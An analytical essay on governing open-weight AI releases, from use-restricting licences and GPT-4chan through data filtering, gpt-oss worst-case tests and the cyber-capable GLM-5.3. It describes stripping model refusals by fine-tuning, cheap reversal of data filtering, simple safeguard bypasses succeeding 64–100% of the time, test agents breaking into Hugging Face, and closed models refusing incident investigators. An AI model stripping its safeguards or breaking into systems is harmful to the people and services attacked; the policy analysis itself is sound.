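*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, a 2020 paper by Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, proposed that developers use licences to ban harmful uses of their models. BigScience adopted such a licence for its BLOOM model in 2022. People kept asking whether BLOOM was still open, so BigScience put the word "open" into the name of the licence's next version, OpenRAIL-M.

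The idea of banning certain uses in a model's licence spread with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI and its academic partners released in August 2022. Its licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), lists 11 forbidden uses, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, must pass on the same bans. The Open Source Definition doesn't allow such limits on use.

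Under the licence, the licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, and users should make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". Both terms are hard to enforce once the model is on someone's own computer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* also announced a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust it, and many switched it off.

It is also unclear who could enforce the bans. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagined a stranger harassing him with a company's improved version of BigScience's model. He couldn't tell from the licence whether he, BigScience or the company could sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

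The share of models under licences that ban certain uses rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months after mid-2022. In May 2025, these licences covered 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, while ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5%, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. They found that tools for checking whether users obey the bans were "severely lacking". A scanner may be able to detect a model in a program, but not how people use the model.

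BigScience's decision to limit use counts against the prediction that volunteers will do so only under pressure from a law, a government or a threat to business. Its members acted mainly on ethical grounds, although a Hugging Face executive made the final decision. But the limits put very little burden on users, because nobody was checking compliance. The prediction may hold better for limits that are enforced.

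### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, trained GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He let the model post there thousands of times without revealing that it was a machine, then put it on Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. EleutherAI had released GPT-J under a licence that gave it no grounds to object.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, proposed that people should have to register, describe their research and sign an agreement before downloading GPT-4chan, as they do for sensitive medical data. In the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page, Kilcher asked for a concrete harm that would have been impossible with GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". The question is reasonable but hard for critics to answer, because people can rarely trace an abusive message to one model.

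Hugging Face first disabled the button for trying the model online but still let people download it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said this followed "a lot of internal debate" and that the page carried clear warnings, according to the AI Incident Database. The company changed its mind after more than 1,000 downloads. Delangue then blocked access and, on 7 June, announced that his staff had "rushed a first version of the gating", a feature that puts conditions on downloads (Fortune (2022)). The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Hugging Face tried to design access for researchers only, but blocked everyone indefinitely in the meantime.

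Users and outside researchers could argue on a public page, but the company made the decision. Two weeks later, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning Kilcher's actions, according to The Gradient. The lasting change was gating, which developers such as Meta later used to collect users' names and agreement to their terms. Gating lets a host restrict access to a model instead of publishing it to everyone or removing it, though an approved user can still pass on a copy.

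Hugging Face's later decisions could also depend on one person's judgement. 404 Media reported that a co-founder had removed a model involving the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, citing rules against political use and impersonation, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION's largest dataset, LAION-5B, came out in March 2022 and listed links to 5.85 billion images, along with their captions. Anyone training a model had to download the images from the web. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained the model on part of LAION-5B. Researchers led by Abeba Birhane had already found pornography and racist material in a smaller LAION dataset in 2021.

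In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links in LAION's dataset led to child sexual abuse images. To avoid viewing the images, he selected entries that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe and had specialist services compare their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

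LAION took the dataset offline at once, and researchers went without an official version for eight months. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. It also helped people who had kept the old dataset find and delete those entries. LAION made these decisions itself. The exception to openness was narrow, since the new version was still free and almost as large, and the law on such images left little room for argument.

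Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Thiel urged hosts to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless safeguards had been added to them. The company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, describing this as the planned retirement of old research models. Users soon uploaded a mirror to the same site. This fits the prediction that older models stay in use after new limits appear, although one mirror doesn't show how many people kept using the model.

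### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai's website became the main place to share add-ons for Stable Diffusion and similar models, which are small files that let a model produce a new style, object or face. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, but users could download one add-on for an actress's face and another for pornography, then combine them on their own computers. In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons and models for imitating identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these files nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the files depicted women.

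Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 under pressure from payment companies, banning content about incest, self-harm and other subjects. Its card processor stopped serving it in May anyway, because Civitai still allowed legal pornography. Days later Civitai banned all models of real people's faces, including those with innocent uses. It said other payment firms had required this before they would continue talks, and it also cited new laws. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime in the United States to publish sexual images of people without their consent, had become law on 19 May.

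Journalists and researchers had documented the problem for about two years, but Civitai made its largest change when it was losing its income. This is good evidence for the prediction about business pressure. Civitai's users could complain in the comments but had no vote, and the women in the images had even less influence over the rules. Some users moved, and 404 Media reported in July 2025 that people had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find, which probably matters for casual users.

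### The Open Source AI Definition

Hosts had begun to limit what they carried, and some people had wanted the Open Source Initiative to relax its principle of unrestricted use, but it refused. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the initiative's site, suggested treating responsible licensing "as a flavor of open", while noting the view of John Weitzmann of Wikimedia that use restrictions don't work.

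The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An AI system qualifies only if people may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, change it and share it. Its developer must also publish the weights and the code. In the Initiative's trial assessments, EleutherAI's Pythia models passed, BLOOM would have needed a different licence to pass, and Meta's Llama 2 failed.

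The definition was less strict about training data. It required developers to describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but not to publish material they couldn't legally share. Critics thought this gave up more of open source's principles than a ban on dangerous uses would have, because outsiders can't fully study or rebuild a model without the data.

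The public commented on drafts, and volunteers voted on which parts of a system a developer should have to release, but the Initiative's board made the final decision. In March 2025 two critics of the definition, Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, ran for the board. The Initiative excluded them from the results because they had struck out part of the agreement that board members must sign. Their exclusion made the election a poor test of whether members accepted the definition.

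A developer who wants a model to count as open source can't ban dangerous uses, but can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute made the best-known attempt to train language models that had never learned the biology most relevant to weapons. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the idea for the project.

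They first had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A document in the training data passed the filter if it contained fewer than two of these terms, as about 92% did. The strict version deleted every document that didn't pass. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, sent those documents to a second program that checked whether they were about the dangerous topics. It deleted about 5% of the documents in that phase, compared with 9% for the strict version.

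The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. It then attacked them by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. The filters did not visibly reduce the models' ability in other subjects.

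The filtered models lacked the information themselves but did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

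The test measured dangerous ability only indirectly. Always choosing the longest answer on its multiple-choice questions scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer without reading them. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many. They expected attackers to have more trouble finding good training material, because the set the researchers used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. EleutherAI published the models and the filter but withheld the documents the filter had removed, a small exception to its usual openness.

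Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens from training data with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as models grew.

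Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. This filter also worked better on larger models, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80. They estimated that one attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 (10 hours on a chip that rents for $5 an hour) if the attacker already had the data.

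That condition matters more for language models than for protein models, since the protein sequences in this study came from a public database. Filtering takes few resources and should stop people who lack the skill or material to undo it, but it is much weaker against a competent group.

### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. Gpt-oss was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, then released the model less than a month later. This is one case in favour of the prediction about delays with a stated purpose.

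Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero. Then they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology version scored slightly above OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four main tests and below it on the other three. It was generally somewhat better than existing open models. The hacking version barely improved, and neither it nor o3 could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI classed o3 as below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss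 was also below that level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI's comparison with other open models was fairly cautious, because it gave only its own model the extra training. Its judgement of the absolute danger is harder to check. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so that judgement depended heavily on the fourth. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for "High" capability in advance, but it didn't disclose them.

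METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including most of the urgent ones. But the review took place under a nondisclosure agreement, considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and didn't cover whether to release the model. METR's report also needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft. OpenAI decided whether to release the model, and neither future users nor people who might be harmed by misuse had a formal say.

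OpenAI also reported that filtering had done little to reduce gpt-oss's ability in biology. The company had reused an older filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a similar model whose datasets had not been halved. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because EleutherAI's filter tried to remove all of the material, and a model can still learn a lot from half of it.

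By November 2026 Tse and colleagues were recommending worst-case tests like OpenAI's as a necessary step before any open-weight release. Such a test can stop a release only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result, and OpenAI never faced that decision with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

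## Open-weight AI developers and hosts under cyber misuse, 2026

In 2025 OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss good at hacking and largely failed. A year later the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks with almost no human help. By then the leading American companies were restricting their best hacking models to approved customers. Open-weight developers changed their rules much less. Z.ai delayed one release by about two weeks and added a condition to its licence. The American company Thinking Machines described how it might release future models in stages.

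### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic regarded it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the selected organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

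The plan resembled coordinated disclosure, except that it applied to a whole model instead of a single flaw. Anthropic set no deadline, but it expected other developers to build similar models before long, so the defenders had only until then to prepare.

Anthropic also chose who got the head start. Everyone else ran the same flawed software and had to wait for patches. Chmura expected attackers to exploit known but unpatched flaws more often. The worry was reasonable, because finding 10,000 flaws doesn't fix them, and curl's maintainers had already learned that reports take longer to check than to produce.

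Anthropic had never offered open weights, so it broke no promise by limiting access. It also limited access to a later model, Mythos 5, which is Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.

### GLM-5.2 and the shrinking lead

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, made the opposite promise in June. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model. SemiAnalysis quoted Z.ai as advertising it as "Pure Open", with "no regional limits, technical access without borders". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at multi-step tasks, for about half the cost.

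Government testers placed it a little further behind in hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, judged its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)). The UK's AI Security Institute reached much the same result in July by two methods, described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

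The institute's first method was to give models 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The second method used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The institute concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

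Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results are a better measure of the gap between models than of the danger to a well-run company. AISI also warned that the figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Price may matter as much as the capability gap. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open model. For the price of one Claude attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek, so each attempt wouldn't need to be as good.

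Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that people were worrying about the wrong model. Saxe describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in, on private machines where no AI company can watch them. The point about oversight is strong, because Z.ai can't disable downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 the way Anthropic can cut off a customer's access to Mythos. It is less certain how much crime would increase. Saxe concedes that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and a model that speeds up break-ins doesn't help criminals launder the proceeds.

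A Lawfare column drew a different conclusion from similar facts, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to focus on securing computer systems. That is good advice whatever happens to open models. But restrictions can still help, because a delay of a few months gives defenders valuable time to patch.

### Hugging Face turns to an open model

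In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own models when some of the test agents broke into Hugging Face, the main host of open models. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, so its staff used the open model GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Investigators have to ask about malicious code and stolen passwords, just as attackers do, so a model that refuses all such questions will fail people during an emergency. An open model also lets the victim keep sensitive evidence on its own machines.

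This is a better example of defensive use than a benchmark score, because the need was real and the closed alternatives had failed. Still, it is one incident, and open weights weren't the only possible remedy. An approval process that takes days is useless during a break-in, but approving incident responders at the main hosts in advance might have worked. OpenAI and Anthropic already did this for other security customers.

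Closed models did the damage in this attack on the community, and an open model helped with the response. The incident therefore gave Hugging Face a practical reason, in addition to its principles, to keep hosting capable models.

The argument over open weights became an industry dispute the same month, when a letter supporting them drew a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nearly everyone involved had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to closed models and lose customers to cheap open ones. On tasks that both models could reliably solve, the British testers paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, according to KrASIA. Nvidia, which bought Hugging Face that autumn, sells the chips people need to run models themselves.

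### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would release the weights two weeks later, after more safety work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then only selected partners could use its most sensitive functions. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

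Z.ai presented the new ability partly as a surprise. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" that the capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that the company had also trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, since training a model to find flaws might also make it better at exploiting them, but the ability was hardly an accident.

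GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from later training. Filtering the original training data, the defence that EleutherAI tested on biology, would probably have done little about skills the model learned afterwards by practice. A developer who wanted a less dangerous model would have had to leave out some of that practice, which would also have made the model less useful to defenders.

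Z.ai added three protections before the release: software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. The first two run only on Z.ai's service, so they don't cover copies on other people's computers. The refusal training is part of the downloaded model, but users can remove it with further training. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model.

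The delay was therefore useful mainly as time for the partners to find and fix flaws. Two weeks is short for that work, since vendors had needed more than 30 days for most of the reports that Project Zero closed in 2026. Z.ai's technical lag gave defenders far more time, with about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights by the date it had promised. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT firm noze, dates the release to 25 August, three days early, while IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the weights on the evening of 28 August. Either date fits the prediction that models usually come out when the developer names a date. But a date is a weaker safeguard than a test, because it arrives whatever the evaluators have found.

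*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models best at exploiting flaws. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open models with hacking skills close to the best. Z.ai argued that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needed "an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and reported that its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

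Some of those flaws were in the Linux kernel and other widely used software, so the work may have done a lot of good. Z.ai's severity count may shrink as maintainers review the flaws, since curl's maintainers considered most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported to them ordinary bugs.

### What the new licence restricts

Z.ai advertised an MIT licence for GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 came with a different licence ten weeks later. noze compared the two texts and found them almost identical, apart from one added condition. A company that lets outsiders run or fine-tune the model as a service must pass a "security review" before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works. Companies that only build the model into their own products are exempt.

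Amazon, for example, needs Z.ai's approval to offer GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers. A small company that rents the model to anonymous customers doesn't need approval, and neither does a ransomware gang that runs it on its own hardware. The added condition doesn't forbid harmful uses or require anyone to keep the safeguards. Stable Diffusion's licence did list prohibited uses, though it was nearly impossible to enforce.

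The strongest argument for reading the condition as a safety measure is that a review could check whether the largest cloud companies, which will serve many of the model's users, watch for misuse. But attackers can use a smaller host, and a host's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its customers are. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, almost five times as often as the full model.

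The condition makes more sense as a way to get paid. Under a plain MIT licence, Amazon could sell access to GLM-5.3 and owe Z.ai nothing. On 6 October Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, began offering the model and sharing the revenue with Z.ai, according to 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*. Z.ai had signed a similar agreement with Alibaba's cloud business and was planning one with Huawei's. The report doesn't connect these agreements with the security review, so the link is an inference. But a company that needs Z.ai's permission has a good reason to offer it a share. Redis changed its licence in 2024 to deal with the same problem and gave a commercial reason.

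The change is slight for most users, who can still run, alter and sell the model. But noze points out that the condition takes GLM-5.3 outside the Open Source Definition, because one kind of use now depends on the licensor's judgement. Z.ai still uses the language of openness, but it has replaced a rule that applied equally to everyone. GLM-5.2 remains available on the old terms, as one would expect if new limits affect only future models.

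### Thinking Machines proposes staged release

Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In it, the company accepts that a release is irreversible and proposes to widen access only when the evidence supports it. A limited group of defenders might first get access to a new model through the company's servers. They could use it to look for weaknesses and patch them, much as Glasswing's members did with Mythos Preview.

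Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build tools for detecting attacks, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. After that, the public would get monitored access, so the company could see what people tried to do with the model. The company would publish the weights last, if at all. It describes these steps as a way to gather evidence that need not end in a full release.

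The steps differ in how much control the company gives up. While people use the model through the company's servers, it can monitor requests, refuse some and cut off users. Fine-tuning on those servers lets users change the model's behaviour, including in harmful ways, but the company still holds the weights and can withdraw access. Once it publishes the weights, it loses all of these powers at once. Under the plan, the company learns as much as possible before publishing them.

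Thinking Machines checked Inkling in three ways before releasing it. Its staff tested for dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, willingness to help with ordinary misuse, and reactions to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested the model: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable people, FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company trained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests for dangerous abilities.

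The copies with refusals removed were no more dangerous than open models that people could already download, so the company concluded that a release would add little risk. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss had been harder because it also included extra training in biology and hacking. That training shows what a determined attacker could teach a model to do, beyond what it can already do once its refusals are removed.

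Comparing a model only with existing open ones also lets the standard weaken. Once GLM-5.3 is available, a developer can release a model that is equally good at hacking and truthfully report that it adds little. Thinking Machines partly anticipated this by calling such a finding "important but not sufficient" and also considering whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The plan omits the most important part, the evidence that would move a model from one stage to the next or stop it. Thinking Machines promised a more detailed framework covering this. Until it appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company is holding a model back for a good reason. The company also sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models on its own servers, so it can earn money while a model stays in a middle stage. That doesn't make the stages a bad idea, but it is a reason to want the conditions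 in writing, since disclosure deadlines work partly because both sides know the date.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Over the summer, CAISI had found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was ahead of GLM-5.2.

Anthropic's own assessment followed on 29 September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also tried simple ways around the model's safeguards, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but that defenders could benefit too.

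In July, NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models, but noted that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. The difference therefore matters mostly for attackers who lack the skill or equipment to alter a model. There may be many of them, so the finding still matters, but stronger refusals wouldn't have made the release safe.

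Anthropic was assessing a competitor, and its results favoured its own products, but other testers reached compatible conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would hinder attackers as well as defenders. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

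Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai listed for Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into attacks, the model scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. On another test, with 869 tasks and a six-hour limit, the model's total was 130 and Mythos 5's was 247, though noze notes that Z.ai hadn't measured the American models itself on that test.

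This pattern is mildly encouraging, since a defender needs only to find a flaw, while an attacker must also exploit it. But the comparison is with Mythos 5, a newer model than the Mythos Preview that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview.

Whether open models are catching up depends on the measure. On an index of hacking tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview suggests a gap of less than five months. The British range of four to seven months covers both, but it was for GLM-5.2. Nobody has shown that the gap kept narrowing after July. By all these estimates, defenders have only months to prepare.

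### The Firefox test

Epoch AI also tested what GLM-5.3 could do to everyday software. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so security fixes appear in the source code before users receive the update. Anyone can study a fix to work out the flaw it corrects. Doing that and then building an attack used to take an expert, and users usually received the update before an attack was ready.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer without a click. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 of computing each. For each release, the researchers gave the model that version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when the version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and otherwise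 left it alone.

Those six were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours, and each time it also rediscovered a flaw that nobody had made public. The experiment showed that a cheap open model could endanger a browser with 200 million users. It also led to a fix, because the researchers told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw. Mozilla closed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, two days before the full report came out.

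*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that the researchers spent about $100,000 on attacking Google's Chrome without success. Better models may succeed. The difference suggests that how a browser is built and updated still matters a great deal, even against an attacker with a capable model.

Epoch AI advised software makers to get fixes to users faster and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Cal.com had responded to a similar danger by making its code private. Mozilla can follow Epoch AI's advice while keeping Firefox's code public, so this is one of the few defences in 2026 that don't require a community to break its promises. It requires more work from developers, and will be harder for small volunteer projects than for Mozilla.

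### Lambert reconsiders

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, argued in a post of 6 October that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which had been available for over a month without much visible effect. Blanco, writing the next day, also knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model.

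Lambert was answering people who had predicted much worse. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, for instance, had said in April that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". Lambert thought that events could disprove such predictions and soon would.

A run of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including GitLab, a service for managing code. People began to call it "Black October". The Binance theft followed on 29 October. A day later, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by his post, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for the expensive change he expected in how the whole industry handles software. He still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure failing.

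He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the page. But criminals have been luring people to web pages for decades, so this is not much of an obstacle. His better argument was that security teams, though under strain, were responding to the emergency by finding and fixing flaws.

The evidence from October doesn't settle the argument, and nobody has shown that open weights caused the wave. A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and defenders find many of these flaws. Closed models were also finding flaws, including the 10,000 from Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. As Lambert noted about Binance, thieves were stealing from crypto exchanges long before these models existed.

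But the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is also weak evidence. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and those who run a model on their own machines leave no records with an AI company. Victims can seldom tell which model, if any, wrote the code used against them. The prediction Lambert's opponents made could be disproved in principle, but it is hard to check. Researchers at the security firm Dream did find that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the attackers had used older tools.

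The benefits of open models are easier to see than the harms. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, Mozilla fixed a flaw that GLM-5.3 had found, and Z.ai offered maintainers free scans. This is partly because defenders publish their successes, while attackers have good reason to hide theirs. A count of known cases will therefore make open models look safer than they are, by an unknown amount.

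Hugging Face continued to offer GLM-5.3, and the model's page recorded 410,074 downloads in one month. In 2022 the company had blocked GPT-4chan, which could do little harm beyond insulting people, after just over 1,000 downloads. GPT-4chan had few legitimate uses, whereas GLM-5.3 can write software and look for flaws, and Hugging Face had already needed to use its predecessor itself. Amazon runs the model for its customers through Bedrock and can refuse to serve someone who misuses it, but Hugging Face cannot stop someone from misusing a copy they have already downloaded.
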